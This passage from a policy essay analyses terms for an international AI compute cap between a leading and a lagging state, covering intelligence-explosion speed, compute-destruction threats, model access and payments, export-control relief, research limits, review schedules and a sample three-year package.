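Forethought's main concern is what happens if Plan A breaks down. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster. Plan A holds software back from about 2030 while the world goes on building chips, and Forethought compares those chips to dry tinder piled up inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. Total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes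 an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so

100-fold more compute: 5² = 25 times faster

10,000-fold more compute: 5⁴ = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Published but forbidden methods add to the danger, because a state that broke the agreement could start using them all at once. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong crosspost objected that some steps take time however many chips one has. If an experiment needs a week to show a result, more compute won't produce it on the first day. The figure of less than a day is therefore hard to believe, but even a much smaller speed-up could leave a government too little time to respond.

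The paper anticipates this problem and proposes an answer it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each state's chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other state.

Forethought doubts that either state would carry out the threat. In a nuclear stand-off, each side holds back because an attack would bring retaliation. Here a state that discovered a breach would have to start the destruction, knowing that it would lose its own data centres too. China would have even less reason to do so because of how the chips are divided. Plan A lets countries keep some chips in storage, out of reach, in roughly the shares they had before the deal: 80% for the United States, 8% for China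 and 12% for the rest. If both states destroyed the working data centres, China would go from a little over half of America's compute to a tenth of it. China would therefore lose the compute it had gained under Plan A if it enforced the agreement.

The leading state worries instead about what China would gain if the agreement failed. If nobody then destroyed anything, China would have far more compute than before and all the published methods. Even if both sides destroyed their data centres, China would keep the methods and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought thinks China could plausibly become dominant, given its industrial strength, and expects that this would put a single dictator in control of the world. Forethought still considers this objection far from decisive, because it thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese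 dominance. But it would like versions that do more to preserve the present balance of power, and readers of its newsletter asked for research on one.

As an alternative, Forethought leans towards stopping growth in the number of chips and letting capability rise slowly through better methods. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips already built. A Lightcone staff member who worked on the scenario favours something similar, and thinks heavy restrictions on compute alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

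These proposals are closer to an equal chip cap than Plan A is, so they face the original objection that if progress comes mainly from methods, the state with better methods gains more from it. Forethought also suggests keeping improvements from secret projects through stronger security and a preference for algorithms that work only on large or specially designed systems. These measures would also slow the spread of improvements to the lagging state, and a long enough delay would cancel the benefit of the cap. Such a plan would need an exception giving the lagging state's declared laboratories access to the protected methods.

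### Access to models and a share of the gains

The leading state could share what its AI produces instead of how to build it. Scher and Thiergart leave benefit sharing out of their analysis but include it in one of their three imagined scenarios. In that scenario, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and in early 2026 an American company builds a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war to prevent an intelligence explosion. The two states then agree that inspectors will mostly check that American development is moving slowly, and in return China might get money from American growth or the previous generation of models.

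The previous generation of American models may be worth very little to China, whose own models are about 6.5 months behind. If American companies replaced their best models every six months, the previous generation would always be between six and 12 months old, and China would nearly always have models as good already. At the present gap, only the current American models would be a good offer. In the story the American lead is presumably much larger, so older models would be a better offer than they are now.

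How the United States provides access also matters. If it hands over the weights, China can run and modify the model indefinitely, and the United States cannot take it back after a breach. If it instead lets Chinese users reach the model on American servers, it can cut them off at any time and may also see what they ask. Either way, Chinese developers could use the model's answers to train their own, a technique called distillation. Distillation may already have halved the American lead, so wider access would transfer real capability, and American companies would object for that reason.

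The lagging state would need to know that it was getting the model it had been promised. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on modern chips that run only code both sides have approved. These could show that the model in use is the one that was tested, though they warn that present chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. More simply, the lagging state could keep a private set of test problems. If the hosted model's scores fell while other customers saw no change, it would have grounds to suspect it was getting a weaker version.

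Money is easier to deliver, but the sums could be enormous. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, so the ratio of American to Chinese output grows about ninefold in ten years. If the two economies started equal, the United States would have to hand over a tenth of its output every year to keep them level, which Congress is unlikely to approve.

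A smaller payment could still persuade a government that cared mostly about jobs and public services. Plan A promises other countries data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of future wealth. The agreement should fix the amount, because each side's accountants would calculate "the gains from AI" differently. Long arguments over how to calculate one payment would suggest that the next might not come. If the lagging state mainly fears a military threat, money won't reduce that fear much.

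### Relief from export controls

Current export controls would keep China from getting as many chips as an equal cap would allow, so the cap should come with enough relief from those controls for China to reach it. Only relief beyond that counts as compensation.

Selling China finished chips is less risky for the United States than selling it the machines that make them. The United States can sell chips in batches, count them on delivery and stop if inspectors find a breach, so it risks only the chips it has already sold. Chip-making machines would let China expand its own production for years after the agreement ended. But the safer offer is again probably the less valuable one to China, since the Communist Party, as Friedman notes, sees technological self-reliance as essential to its security.

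Washington also can't grant all of this relief alone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands, against their will, into the controls it began imposing in October 2022. Both countries would have to change their rules before their companies could sell the restricted machines. They resisted parts of the controls, so they might welcome the change, but they could ask for something in return.

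American opponents of relief have a serious argument that chips sold during a three-year agreement would reach China in the years when they mattered most. Anthropic calls chips the most important ingredient in AI development and the controls incredibly successful, and it expects AI to transform society by 2028. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead to gain time, although it also recommends building a data centre whose activities outsiders could fully verify. A government could follow both recommendations for a while, but an equal cap would eventually force it to choose between them.

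Legal sales do have one advantage for the leading state, which is that new chips, unlike smuggled ones, could carry hardware that reports their location. The hardware would determine location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer servers around the world. Engineers would have to protect each chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

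Either side could undermine the relief. American officials might approve sales on paper but delay the licences, which China would notice when deliveries slowed despite clean inspection reports. Chinese buyers might divert some chips to secret sites, and inspectors would then find fewer chips in declared data centres than the sellers had shipped.

### Limits on algorithmic research

Slower research could make the lead in methods grow more slowly, though it would not remove the lead. Suppose a limit halved the pace of progress in both states on a logarithmic scale, so that threefold a year became 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold became 1.6-fold. If the states advanced separately, a lead of 1.5 would reach 2.4 after five years instead of 3.7. If the lagging state copied its rival at a constant delay, the lead would shrink from 1.5 to about 1.2, because the rival would make less progress during the delay.

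The lagging state should therefore care less about such a limit if it is good at copying, and more if secrecy has forced it to work alone. Under the limit, it would also give up some of its chance to overtake the leader through research.

Nobody is likely to enforce a limit on research completely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that some other AI activities would be harder to check. To detect research that uses few chips, Scher and Thiergart suggest using whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and tracking important staff, but they are unsure how well these methods would work. Many past discoveries needed very little hardware, so a ban on research could reward the state that was better at hiding its researchers.

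One reader of the Plan A announcement thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would defeat any agreement based on large data centres. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says such sudden breakthroughs have been rare. If the reply is right, a limit on large experiments alone would cover most of the research that mattered, and inspectors already in the data centres could enforce it. The signs of evasion would be well-known researchers who stopped publishing or disappeared from their usual employers, and models that improved without more compute or any declared change in method.

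### A fixed term with scheduled revision

A fixed term for the caps addresses the lagging state's complaint about permanent second place, which no transfer of chips or money can do. The leading state also gives up less by agreeing to a fixed term than by making most other concessions, because its own forecasts may be wrong and it may want to revise the caps too.

The term shouldn't be too long, since arms control agreements often end early. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the end of New START. For this reason, Plan A aims for its agreement to finish its work within a decade or two. An equal cap that didn't restrict methods would need a shorter term. If the two states progress separately at the rates used above, the lead in methods grows by a quarter in about 15 months, so yearly reviews would be sensible and waiting five years would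 be too long.

Negotiators could let each annual review adjust the chip totals by formula. Both states might train a model with the same compute in a data centre they both trusted and compare the results. That would measure the lead in methods more directly than anything available now, but each state would get a larger share of chips at the next division by performing badly on purpose, so the review is more useful for deciding whether to continue than for calculating a new ratio.

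The agreement must also specify what happens if a review ends in disagreement. If the cap simply continues, the state that likes it can refuse every change, much as the five nuclear-weapon states could after 1995. If the cap ends at once, both states will order chips and build power stations in advance, and the one with more factories will gain more. Friedman recommends withdrawal periods, reversible concessions and domestic laws that can survive a change of leaders. A year's notice followed by gradual increases in the cap would make a sudden race less attractive, though it wouldn't stop a state that had decided to cheat. Large orders for chips or electricity beyond what a state could use under the cap would show that it expected the agreement to end.

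### A sample package

Suppose the leading state has 9 million chips, the lagging state has 1 million, and the lead in methods is 1.5. The following package relies mostly on concessions that inspectors can check and the leading state can deliver in stages.

- Both states accept a cap of 5 million chips each. The leading state's companies sell their 4 million surplus chips to buyers in the lagging state, 1 million each quarter for a year. Each sale depends on a clean inspection, and inspectors count chips without reading code.
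- The leading state's companies offer their current public models to users in the lagging state on the same day as to other foreign customers, and keep the weights.
- Neither government adds new legal barriers to publishing research or hiring foreign researchers, though both may protect laboratories against theft.
- The agreement lasts three years, with a review every year and 12 months' notice for withdrawal.

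Selling surplus chips instead of storing them removes the risk that the leading state would switch them back on. The owners would also be paid for chips they would otherwise have to leave idle.

The three-year term suits the earlier example, in which the lagging state would have caught up in chips after about three years, because the cap would expire before it began to hold that state back. The third clause protects diffusion, which the lagging state's position mostly depends on. The package leaves out a compensating ratio because nobody can measure the lead well enough. It also leaves out compulsory sharing of methods, because the leading state could never undo the sharing.

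| Term | Objection from the leading state | Objection from the lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cap and chip sales | The rival ends up with five times the chips it had, and keeps them if it leaves | The next American president could stop the sales halfway |
| Access to models | Its developers will distil them | The leading state can cut off access in a crisis and keeps its best models in-house |
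| No new barriers to diffusion | The government loses a way to protect its lead | Companies can become more secretive without any new law |
| Three-year term | Three years is enough for the rival to catch up | The leading state has the larger chip industry and will expand faster afterwards |

Some of these objections conflict. The leading state could reduce its risk by selling the chips more slowly, but at 333,000 a quarter the two totals would become equal only on the day the agreement expired. Faster sales would reassure the lagging state but leave American inspectors less time to find out whether it was complying.
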